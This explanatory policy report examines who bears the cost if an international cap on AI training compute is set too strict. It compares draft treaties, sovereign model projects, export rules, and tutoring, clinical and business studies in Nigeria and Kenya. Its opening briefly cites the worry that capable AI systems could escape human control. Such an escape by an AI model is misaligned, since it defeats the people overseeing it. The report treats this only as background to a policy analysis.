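# Who Bears the Cost if an International AI Compute Cap Is Too Strict

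## What is a training-compute cap, and when is it too strict?

A training-compute cap limits how much computation a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Some researchers want states to agree on an international cap because they think that sufficiently capable AI systems could escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows how much computation it takes to make a system dangerous, so states could set the cap too high to prevent one. The cap is too strict if it forbids systems that would have been safe, along with any benefits they would have brought to medicine, farming, schooling or wages.

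The two mistakes may hurt different people. Would a cap that is too low fall hardest on poorer countries (those the World Bank classifies as low- or middle-income) and on states still trying to build their own AI capability? No such cap has ever been in force, so the evidence is indirect and comes from draft treaties, economic models, surveys and the history of other safety rules.

### Why count operations?

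A current AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts step by step until the model predicts text or performs tasks well. Each adjustment involves arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. A single addition or multiplication of such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. The similar abbreviation FLOPS usually means operations per second, a measure of a machine's speed.

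Regulators care about what a model can do, which a count of operations does not measure directly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) defends the count on practical grounds. Tests of a model's abilities can find only the dangers that testers thought to look for, while a count is objective and a regulator can apply it before a dangerous ability appears. The count also tracks computing power, which developers need to build frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The computing power behind top models grew by a factor of about 1.5 billion in fourteen years. Enforcement is also easier because very few companies produce the hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

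Training compute is still a rough guide to a model's capability. Two models trained with the same amount can differ a good deal if one had better data or a better algorithm. Some recent gains also come from letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers, which a cap on training compute would not limit. The European Union's AI Act therefore uses a FLOP threshold to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny, whereas a cap would prohibit models above the threshold.

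### Two draft agreements

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a complete treaty text. States would prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, which the text calls the Moratorium Threshold. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. The text describes compute as a "proxy" for capability and separately bans AI at or above human level, regardless of the compute used. The parties would review the threshold at least once a year.

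In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards AI as a threat to human survival, published a longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It also forbids new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires prior approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. To make the limit hard to evade, it would ban clusters of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. An H100 is an Nvidia processor that performs up to 990 trillion operations a second, and 16 of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Running without pause at that theoretical peak, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A thousand running at half that speed would need about 23 days.

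The drafts share the same headline figure but would take different things away from people. Miotti's covers "possession and use" as well as development. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its agreement, by 2025 developers had used more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit, to train each of about 30 models, starting with GPT-4. Read literally, Miotti's text would require people to stop using all of them. Scher and colleagues leave existing models in service and restrict only how much further training developers may give them (10^23 FLOP), so users would lose only what would have come next. Their draft also lets the agreement's technical body authorise runs above the cap for purposes it judges safe, with medical technology and self-driving vehicles among the examples. The size of the loss would depend heavily on how generously that body used this power.

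The limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, were each less capable than the best model of their time, yet training them took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively, according to estimates that Scher and colleagues cite.

### How better algorithms loosen a cap

A fixed compute cap does not hold AI at a fixed level of capability, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. In the historical trend that Scher and colleagues rely on, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If that rate continued, a training run of C operations t years after signing would achieve what took 3^t × C operations on the day of signing. The multiplier is 9 after two years and 243 after five. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would thus permit, a little over two years on, the kind of model that required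 10^25 FLOP at the start, without any change to the treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also concludes that a compute limit by itself does not pause AI development, even if it lies below what developers commonly use.

Under Miotti's draft, the parties would lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues also allow for changes to the threshold, but they do not think lowering it is enough, because inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters of chips until the rule covered ordinary home computers. Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose therefore restricts research into more efficient AI chips and into general training methods that would greatly raise capability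 or cut the compute required. It permits work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation.

How long a mistake lasts depends more on this restriction than on the number chosen for the cap. Suppose the states set the cap too low. If research continues and nobody lowers the cap, developers will be able to build the safe models it first excluded within a few years, so the loss is a delay. (By the same process, a cap that began at the right level becomes too loose.) If research stops, those models stay excluded until someone raises the cap. The threefold rate may overstate how fast the cap would loosen, because it comes from years when researchers could test their ideas at ever larger scale, which a cap would prevent. Even at half that rate on a logarithmic scale, though, the cap would loosen tenfold in little more than four years.

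### Too strict and too loose

Suppose models become dangerous at a level of training compute D, and the cap is set at C. The cap is too strict if C is below D, because it forbids the safe models between C and D, and too loose if C is above D, because it permits the dangerous models between D and C. This simplifies the problem, since danger also depends on data, algorithms and how people use a model, so D is really a blurry range that moves over time. Under this definition, a critic who claims that a cap is too strict must show that it forbids models that would have been safe, not just that it is expensive or forbids useful models.

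Nobody can verify that condition when the states choose the level. Scher and colleagues write that "nobody knows" what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. They infer that the cap should be low, because setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low. The inference is a good one if one accepts the premise, but a negotiator who fears a loose cap more than a strict one will place C below the best estimate of D. If that estimate is reasonably good, the cap will be too strict more often than too loose, even if everyone reasoned well. The forgone benefit is what people would have gained from the safe models that the cap forbids or delays. Like an insurance premium, it can be worth giving up even if the disaster never happens, but someone still bears the loss.

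An overly strict cap is also harder to correct from experience than an overly loose one. An accident may reveal that a cap is too loose, perhaps too late, but nothing comparable reveals that one is too strict, because nobody builds the models whose safety is in doubt. Some proposals partly address this problem. MIRI's agreement would let its technical body test new models in secure conditions and revise the thresholds based on the results. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use broad tests of ability to recalibrate a compute limit as algorithms improve. However, they also want a substantial safety margin while such tests remain imprecise, and a wider margin means a lower cap.

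### Delay and permanent loss

The harm from an overly strict cap depends heavily on how long it lasts. If a safe model just above the limit would have helped doctors catch a common cancer early, a ten-year cap would deny that help to patients who fall ill during those ten years, and a permanent cap would deny it to all later patients as well. The ten-year cap does less harm in total, but patients who die while it is in force lose as much as they would under a permanent one.

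Drafters have thought much less about how a cap should end than about how it should begin. Finke looked at earlier arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found none that specifies conditions under which the whole treaty lapses. They mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early. For AI, Finke separates conditions for raising the limit from conditions for ending the agreement, and compares several candidates. A fixed term is easy to verify, but developers who expect it to lapse can spend the time preparing to advance rapidly once it does. A panel of experts could judge whether the risk has fallen far enough, though a government may resent a panel that is more cautious than it is. The treaty could also omit any provision for ending, in which case the general law of treaties makes withdrawal difficult.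 Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for resuming development, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

Both drafts make ending the cap depend on evidence of safety. Miotti's lets an international agency lift the moratorium once it has compelling evidence that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and its successors. Scher and colleagues suggest, among other conditions, a research field with a years-long record of success at making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. They expect this could take decades and doubt that five years would be enough. A cap meant to be temporary could therefore last for the rest of the life of someone who is sixty when it takes effect.

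### The position in December 2026

No compute cap is in force anywhere, but the idea of holding back AI development has spread from research groups to the industry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) record in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. By then, an open letter that employees of AI companies had launched in July had more than 1,300 signatures. It asked the US government to back international work on tools for pacing AI development. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already in the lead. Axios also reported in September 2026 that the United States and China would open a dialogue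 on AI ("U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions").

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, puts no limit on the speed of development, though it can look like a first step towards a cap. According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. These promises are voluntary and carry no penalties. Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The text leaves open later legislation and does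 not bind any other country. In Gan's model of three competing companies, which is an illustration rather than a forecast, the accord fails to slow the race because each company still gains as much as before from getting ahead.

### Who is bound, who loses, who is protected

Economists use the word "incidence" for who finally bears a cost, as opposed to who the law names. A payroll tax on employers, for example, may come largely out of wages. A treaty capping compute would bind states, which would then forbid certain training runs by companies on their territory, and the owners of those companies would lose some profit. But the model that a company never trained might have served a clinic or a farmers' cooperative on another continent, in a country with no such company to restrain and perhaps no part in setting the cap. The people the cap protects are another group, and they may live somewhere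 else again. Finke thinks the important risks threaten all of humanity, including people in states that do no AI development, so a villager who would never have used the forbidden model could still have been harmed by it. The treaty's text would identify only the states, not the people who go without the model or the people who are safer.

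## Whose AI projects would a strict cap stop?

Very few countries have companies that would need to cancel large training runs. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computation AI models take to train, had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. By the developer's home country, 26 are American, four Chinese, two French and one Saudi. This counts Google's models as American, although its DeepMind laboratory is in London. Epoch could not rule out another 22 models near the threshold. Many of the estimates are rough, because developers often keep the details secret and Epoch has to infer compute from test scores. When Epoch tried that method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

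The two draft treaties set the threshold ten times lower, at 10^24 FLOP, and would affect more countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025), which uses Epoch's data, listed 20 countries and territories with at least one model above 10^23 FLOP by August 2026. The number with a model above 10^24 is therefore probably between four and twenty. None of the twenty is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and only China and Ukraine were classed as middle-income by the World Bank in 2025. Being on the list may mean little, since a model with authors in several countries counts for each of them.

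Far more models exceed Miotti's proposed cap now than when it was proposed. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of strategic competition between states, gives the median training compute of the notable models in Epoch's database for each year. The median was 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP in 2023, about a sixteenth of the cap, and 4.1 × 10^24 in 2025, four times the cap. The 2025 median covers only the 37 models with a compute estimate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable American models, 30 Chinese and five South Korean for that year, so most have no estimate. The models without estimates include some of the largest, which suggests that the true median is not much lower.

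Whether China or the United States has more frontier models depends on which models are counted. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains and industrial policy, uses a broader sample of 164 frontier models from 2025 and puts China ahead, 79 to 68. The rest of the world has only 17 models in this sample, about a tenth of the total.

### What a project may train

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can check it against the cap. Training takes roughly

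compute ≈ 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the computer works out how to adjust it. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token, and only that active fraction counts.

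Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the cap. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same text takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about six times the cap. At 15 trillion tokens, the largest model the cap allows has about 11 billion parameters. A developer who wanted 70 billion could comply by using 2.4 trillion tokens, about a sixth of the text, but would get a worse model.

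Switzerland's Apertus shows how the line could run through the middle of one national project. Its developers released it in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and trained both on about 15 trillion tokens. The cap would permit the smaller version, at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and forbid the larger. Neither is near the frontier, yet the canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents and found it better at this than Meta's Llama Scout, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington that tracks government-backed AI projects.)

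South Korea's government has paid for several models as part of a plan to become one of the top three AI powers. A group led by SK Telecom built one of them, A.X K1. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that the model has 33 billion active parameters, out of 519 billion, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. These figures imply 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, twice the cap. The group needed at most 1,536 Nvidia chips and about 73 days.

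For Brazil and Mexico there is only a feasibility study. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) examines what either country would need to train its own general-purpose model for science, government and education. It assumes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, based on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, because that scale is large enough to be useful and well documented enough to copy. A government that followed this plan would use three times the compute the cap allows.

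The table compares these projects with some models from the leading countries. The Swiss and Korean figures come from the formula above, the Brazilian and Mexican figure is the study's assumption, and the rest are Epoch's estimates.

| Model or plan | Home country | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of a 10^24 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 8 billion parameters | Switzerland | 7.2 × 10^23 | 0.7 |
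| A.X K1 | South Korea | 2 × 10^24 | 2 |
| Feasibility study | Brazil or Mexico | 3 × 10^24 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | about 4 × 10^24 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | United States | about 5 × 10^24 | 5 |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | Switzerland | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6 |
| Aramco Metabrain | Saudi Arabia | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11 |
| Mistral Large 2 | France | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 |
| Grok-3 | United States | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460 |

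Even Epoch AI's better estimates can be wrong by a factor of three, and its weaker ones by a factor of ten or thirty. A threefold error could move A.X K1 or DeepSeek-R1 across the cap or close to it, but it would not change which side Mistral or Grok is on.

Which developers a cap binds depends on how strict it is. If states had set the cap at 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, only two of the models for which Epoch gives a figure would have exceeded it, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, both American. A cap of 10^25 would also bind French and Saudi developers, and a cap of 10^24 would add Swiss and Korean developers and anyone who takes up the Brazilian plan. Each lower threshold brings in developers who have less money and whose models are less plausibly dangerous.

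### What poorer countries are building

Direct losses among poorer countries would be small at first, because few of them train large models. Ten countries, all low- or middle-income according to CNAS, started their first government-backed AI project in the first half of 2026, among them Ghana, Nepal, Pakistan and Paraguay. But 80 per cent of new projects worldwide in that period were for infrastructure such as data centres. India has eleven projects, more than any other country, and showed two home-grown models, Sarvam and Param2, at a summit in Delhi in February 2026. Worldwide, CNAS counts only 21 projects that train a model from scratch, and about two-thirds of such models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, so many would fit under the cap.

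Most other national model projects adapt a foreign company's freely downloadable model to local languages and needs. This takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would still allow a good deal of it. But the cap would restrict the companies that train the original models. Of the 25 projects that disclose their base model, 14 use Meta's Llama, while projects in Egypt and Uganda use Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Epoch AI, the largest version of Llama 3 took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 took 7.9 × 10^24. Ugandan developers could keep using the Qwen they have, and smaller successors, but not a successor of that size. The cap can therefore block the next stage of a country's model project even if the country has no training run of its own to cancel.

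The draft's limit on chips would also affect places that its limit on training would not. The University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million for computing equipment that African researchers will share, and it aims to serve about 100 users in the first year. The grant could well buy more than the 16 H100 chips that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. If it did, the university could keep its machine but would have to accept inspection, even though nothing it plans comes near 10^24 FLOP.

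### Would a cap freeze the ranking?

A strict cap would stop the leaders from building their next models. It would also deny the countries behind them the chance to catch up, a loss that is harder to measure and the one critics mean when they complain that a cap freezes the ranking. By 2025, the largest training run in the data that *AI Sovereignty* uses had reached 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If states then agreed to limit all new models to 10^24 FLOP and leave existing ones in service, as Scher and colleagues propose, the same rule would apply to everyone, but American companies would keep a model trained with 500 times the compute that a Korean or Brazilian developer could use. Critics of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty make a similar complaint about its division of states into nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states.

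The unfairness comes from the exemption for existing models rather than the cap itself. Miotti's draft would end the leaders' head start, but would do so by removing models that millions of people already rely on. The only other obvious way to give latecomers an equal position under a low cap is to let them train up to the level the leaders have reached.

How long the head start lasts depends on algorithmic research. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a new model at the cap would match today's 5 × 10^26 FLOP model after a little under six years, since 3^5.7 is about 500. But Scher and colleagues want to restrict that research to make their cap effective, and the restriction would also preserve the head start.

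Defenders of a cap can answer that most states would lose little from it, because they could never have afforded to train frontier models anyway. The cost of frontier training grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and two countries hold about 90 per cent of the relevant computing power (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars each. Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6 per cent of the American total (Cai and Guan 2026, *The Differentiated Global South*). Even second-tier developers, such as Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, are in rich countries (Irwin, Wu and Barez 2026, *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*).

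A cap of 10^24 FLOP would stop projects that cost a few million dollars as well as $500 million projects at the frontier. Our World in Data equates 10^23 FLOP with training costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Ten times that compute would cost millions of dollars, which many middle-income governments and some universities could afford.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with the reason for making the treaty global. There would be little need to bind third countries if none of them could catch up. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would reach their level, "likely in a couple of years". If they are right, some country has a real chance to catch up, though it is probably a rich middle power and not Ghana.

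A better defence of a cap is that the ranking would not stay fixed without one. *Artificial Intelligence* measures concentration by adding up the squares of each country's percentage share of frontier models, so a score of 10,000 would mean one country makes all of them. The score rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. Epoch AI finds that spending on large training runs grows 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the leaders' spending would grow about eighty-fold in five years relative to that of a country whose budget stayed flat. Under a cap, the leaders could not train anything larger than a follower is allowed to, so Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their proposal. A follower will think it has lost a great deal if it compares the cap with a fair race, but without a cap it may fall further behind each year.

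Some governments can also gain from AI models without building them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than owning it. This is persuasive as long as the foreign supplier stays willing to provide access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before it gave any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access is a privilege the producing state can withdraw within days. For a government that fears this, a weaker model of its own has value beyond its test scores, and a strict cap would limit how good that model could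 be.

### A ceiling for some countries only

The United States has already tried to cap other countries' compute. In January 2025 its Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Germany and South Korea, could buy chips without limit. China, Russia and other states under an American arms embargo could buy essentially none. Nearly all other countries, from India and Brazil to Poland and Switzerland, had a national quota of about 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027, with larger amounts for governments that signed agreements with Washington and for companies that met its security standards. American officials wanted to keep the most advanced training in the United States and allied countries, and to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. All eighteen allies were rich, so the rule restricted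 every low- and middle-income country.

The most audible objections came from the governments of fairly wealthy countries. The rule split the European Union, leaving France and Germany unrestricted but putting Poland and Portugal under a quota. Polish ministers protested, and two members of the European Commission publicly expressed concern. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, partly because it demoted dozens of countries to second-tier status. The quotas had no time to do measurable harm, so the episode is evidence only of how governments react to such a ranking. Suspicion continued after the rule was rescinded, and in February 2026 CNAS (2026) described many countries as hedging against the possibility that Washington would change the rules or restrict access.

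A uniform cap would treat Poland and the United States alike, ending the unequal treatment Poland objected to when it faced a quota of 50,000 chips and its neighbours had none. The cap would also be far stricter than that quota. Running at half their peak speed, 50,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations, the most the draft treaties allow for training a model, in about eleven hours. In three months, they could train a model using nearly 200 times that much computation. Under the treaty, Poland would accept the much lower limit in return for binding the United States to it too, and American companies would still have the models they had already trained.

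## How much of AI's benefit to poorer countries needs models above the cap?

A strict cap can hurt even countries that train no large models, by stopping foreign companies from training models those countries would have used. Poorer countries have the fewest doctors and teachers, so they have the most to gain from software that can do part of a professional's work. They would lose the most from a strict cap only if that help had to come from new models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, the limit in both draft treaties. Models already in use, and new ones below the limit, might provide much of it.

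### Using large models without building them

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* examines what AI means for the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. It recommends that governments first adopt existing tools, then adapt them to local languages, laws and conditions, and then advance to building frontier models. The report considers this last step unrealistic for most developing countries in the near future. It expects the largest benefits from adaptation, because tools made elsewhere often fit badly. For example, one medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests when Nigerian clinicians used it.

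Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, said at the report's launch that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI. His remark is mostly about who has to build the models, so it is weak evidence that a strict cap would do these economies little harm. The report also observes that because a few companies spend heavily on models, everyone else can customise them cheaply, and it suggests starting with Llama, Qwen or Mistral. The largest versions of all three exceed the proposed cap, so a government could follow the World Bank's advice and still depend on large models.

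The World Bank estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7 per cent it expects in high-income countries. Generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of jobs at risk of automation in developing economies and 14.2 per cent in rich ones. AI would therefore help 3.6 jobs for every job it threatens in poorer countries, against 1.3 in rich countries. If a cap took away AI altogether, poorer countries would give up more benefit for each job protected. However, these figures are estimates of how well the tasks in each occupation suit AI, not measurements of actual gains. They also do not separate the jobs that today's models could help with from those that would need a larger model.

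### Power, internet and skills

Many people in poorer countries cannot use the models that already exist. In low-income countries, less than half of people have electricity and about a quarter have internet access, according to the World Bank. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32 per cent of rural schools lack regular electricity and 68 per cent lack a consistent internet connection. Nearly nine in ten of the region's ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text, so they cannot learn from a written chatbot.

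A better model would do little about most of this. A Google Health tool that screens eye photographs for damage from diabetes rejected more than a fifth of the pictures nurses took, because the clinics were too dark. Uploads took over a minute, compared with seconds in the laboratory. Some developers design around such limits. Ask Viamo Anything, a service with users in Botswana, Pakistan and Zambia, answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call. Callers don't need a smartphone or the ability to read, and the model can run in a distant data centre.

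These obstacles reduce how much poorer countries would lose from a strict cap in its early years, but they may not last as long as the cap. The World Bank and its partners aim to bring energy to 300 million people in sub-Saharan Africa by 2030, while Scher and colleagues expect the conditions for lifting their cap to take decades. A village that gains power and internet in the cap's fifth year could use better models in the sixth, but the cap would have barred developers from training them.

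### Tutoring in Nigeria

Three field studies show what large language models have done for people in poorer countries so far. The most encouraging, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), tested an after-school English programme in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Pupils of about fifteen used Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4. In June and July 2024, they worked in pairs at a shared computer for up to twelve 90-minute sessions, while a teacher supplied an opening prompt and kept them on task. A lottery assigned 657 volunteers to the programme and 671 to a control group, which had only its normal lessons.

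Pupils who won a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. That test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which the control group had less reason to learn. The gain was 0.24 on English alone and 0.21 on the schools' own end-of-year English exam. De Simone and colleagues calculate that the programme produced as much learning as one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling, partly because pupils there normally learn so little.

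Only 64 per cent of the programme group and 50 per cent of the control group took the final test. The result stays positive when the researchers adjust for the missing pupils, but falls to 0.16 when they leave out the largest school. San Martin and Sajid (2025), who checked *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* for the World Bank, reproduced every table and figure from the original data. Their check confirms the arithmetic but does not show how much of the gain came from the chatbot rather than from up to 18 extra hours of supervised English.

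An older result suggests that effective tutoring software does not need a large model. De Simone and colleagues cite an after-school programme in India whose software adjusted exercises to each pupil's level without a language model. Over four and a half months, pupils gained 0.37 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.23 in Hindi. The Nigerian pupils made a similar gain in language in a third of the time, and their tutor needed no specially written questions. GPT-4 may therefore have made such tutoring faster and cheaper to set up, rather than possible for the first time.

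### Medical advice in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of likely mistakes. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. But the share of patients who later said they were not feeling better was 3.8 per cent with AI and 4.3 per cent without, a difference small enough to be chance. Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, which supplied the model, GPT-4o.

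A randomised trial in the same chain then tested whether the tool improved patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favours the tool, but the plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so there may have been no benefit. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans, and the model cost about four cents per patient.

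A stronger model had little room to do more in these clinics. Treatment failed for only about 20 in 1,000 patients without AI, so even a perfect adviser could not have prevented more failures than that. The advice was also mostly good already. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 92 per cent of its responses mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet the clinicians fully followed only one in five. Korom and colleagues think the main bottleneck in medical AI has moved from the models to their use in practice. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it was fast, since advice that arrives after the clinician has spoken to the patient is hard to act on. A public clinic with weaker supervision might have more errors to prevent, and Agweyu and colleagues expect the tool could help more there.

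### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan business owners. A random selection of them got access to a GPT-4 assistant that offered business advice. The published version reports no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but chose to act on different parts of it.

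If poorer owners lack the experience to tell which advice suits their business, a more knowledgeable model will not necessarily help them. A model might help if it could judge the owner's situation well enough to give only suitable advice. Each of the three experiments tested a single model, so none measures what a larger model would add.

### What a cap would have taken away

All three studies used models trained with far more compute than the proposed cap allows. Epoch AI estimates from hardware and training time that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Its estimate for GPT-4o is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but this figure is rough. Elsewhere Epoch AI gives a range of 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and even the low end is ten times the cap.

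| Study | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of a 10^24 cap | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Simone and colleagues, tutoring | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 | English scores up 0.24 standard deviations |
| Agweyu and colleagues, medical advice | GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 | Better records, no clear change in treatment failure |
| Otis and colleagues, business advice | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 | No detectable average change in revenue or profit |

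A cap that took effect now but left existing models in service, as Scher and colleagues propose, would remove none of these benefits. Miotti's draft would ban the use of both models, which would remove all of these benefits, at least until someone rebuilt the tools on a smaller model. Penda could switch easily because AI Consult works with any general-purpose model, though perhaps less well with a weaker one.

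A cap that allows existing models to stay in service does not guarantee that their owners will keep offering them. A company that could not train a replacement would have good reason to keep selling its old model, but it could still raise the price or leave markets where it earns little. This is less of a risk with models that anyone can download. Meta cannot take back the copies people already have of the largest Llama 3.1, which Epoch AI estimates took as much compute to train as GPT-4o. However, the World Bank finds that the share of notable new models that are downloadable has been falling since 2020.

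A defender of larger models can point out that the models available in 2022 could also have been called good enough for poorer countries. If states had imposed a cap of 10^24 FLOP then, OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4. If algorithms improved threefold a year, developers would have needed just under three years to reach GPT-4's level within the cap, and a little over three to reach GPT-4o's. There is some evidence that efficient training narrows the gap. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V2 at 10^24 FLOP, but the model's benchmark scores were those Epoch would expect from a model trained with 4.6 times as much compute.

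The pupils in Benin City would have gone without their tutor in the meantime. Since GPT-4 caused no catastrophe, that would have been a real loss from strictness. The measured loss to Penda's patients and the average Kenyan business owner would have been close to zero. This history supports the claim that larger models bring new benefits to poorer countries, but the benefits researchers have measured there are smaller than the advance in the models might suggest.

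### How small models depend on large ones

The World Bank uses the term "small AI" for tools that run where power, internet and devices are scarce. Nuru, a phone app that works offline, diagnosed crop disease from leaves better than agricultural advisers did. In Ghana, pupils who practised mathematics by text message with an AI tutor called Rori gained nearly a year of learning in eight months, at a cost of about $5 per pupil.

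A model small enough for a phone is unlikely to come near the cap. By the formula of six operations per parameter per token, a model with a billion parameters would have to train on 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP, eleven times as many as the Swiss model Apertus used. But this counts only the small model's own training, and the World Bank notes that developers typically adapt small models from larger ones.

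One way to do so is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large model's answers to many questions. The small model can pick up abilities that would be hard for a model of its size to learn from ordinary text. In January 2025 DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times the compute that the cap would allow. A ban on large models can therefore also hold back the small models that would be trained on their answers.

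How far it would do so depends on what happens to the existing teachers. If they stay in service, developers can keep distilling them for as long as the cap lasts, and the best of them were trained with hundreds of times the compute the cap would permit. The students would keep improving until they had learned most of what those teachers can pass on, then fall behind where they would have been with new teachers. A treaty would also have to specify whether a teacher's training compute counts toward its student's total. If it did, hardly any distilled model would comply.

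Some commercial models called small would still exceed the cap. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o mini, the cheaper version of GPT-4o, took between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. A strict cap could forbid new cheap models as well as more capable ones, and a school or clinic with little money may care more about the cheap ones.

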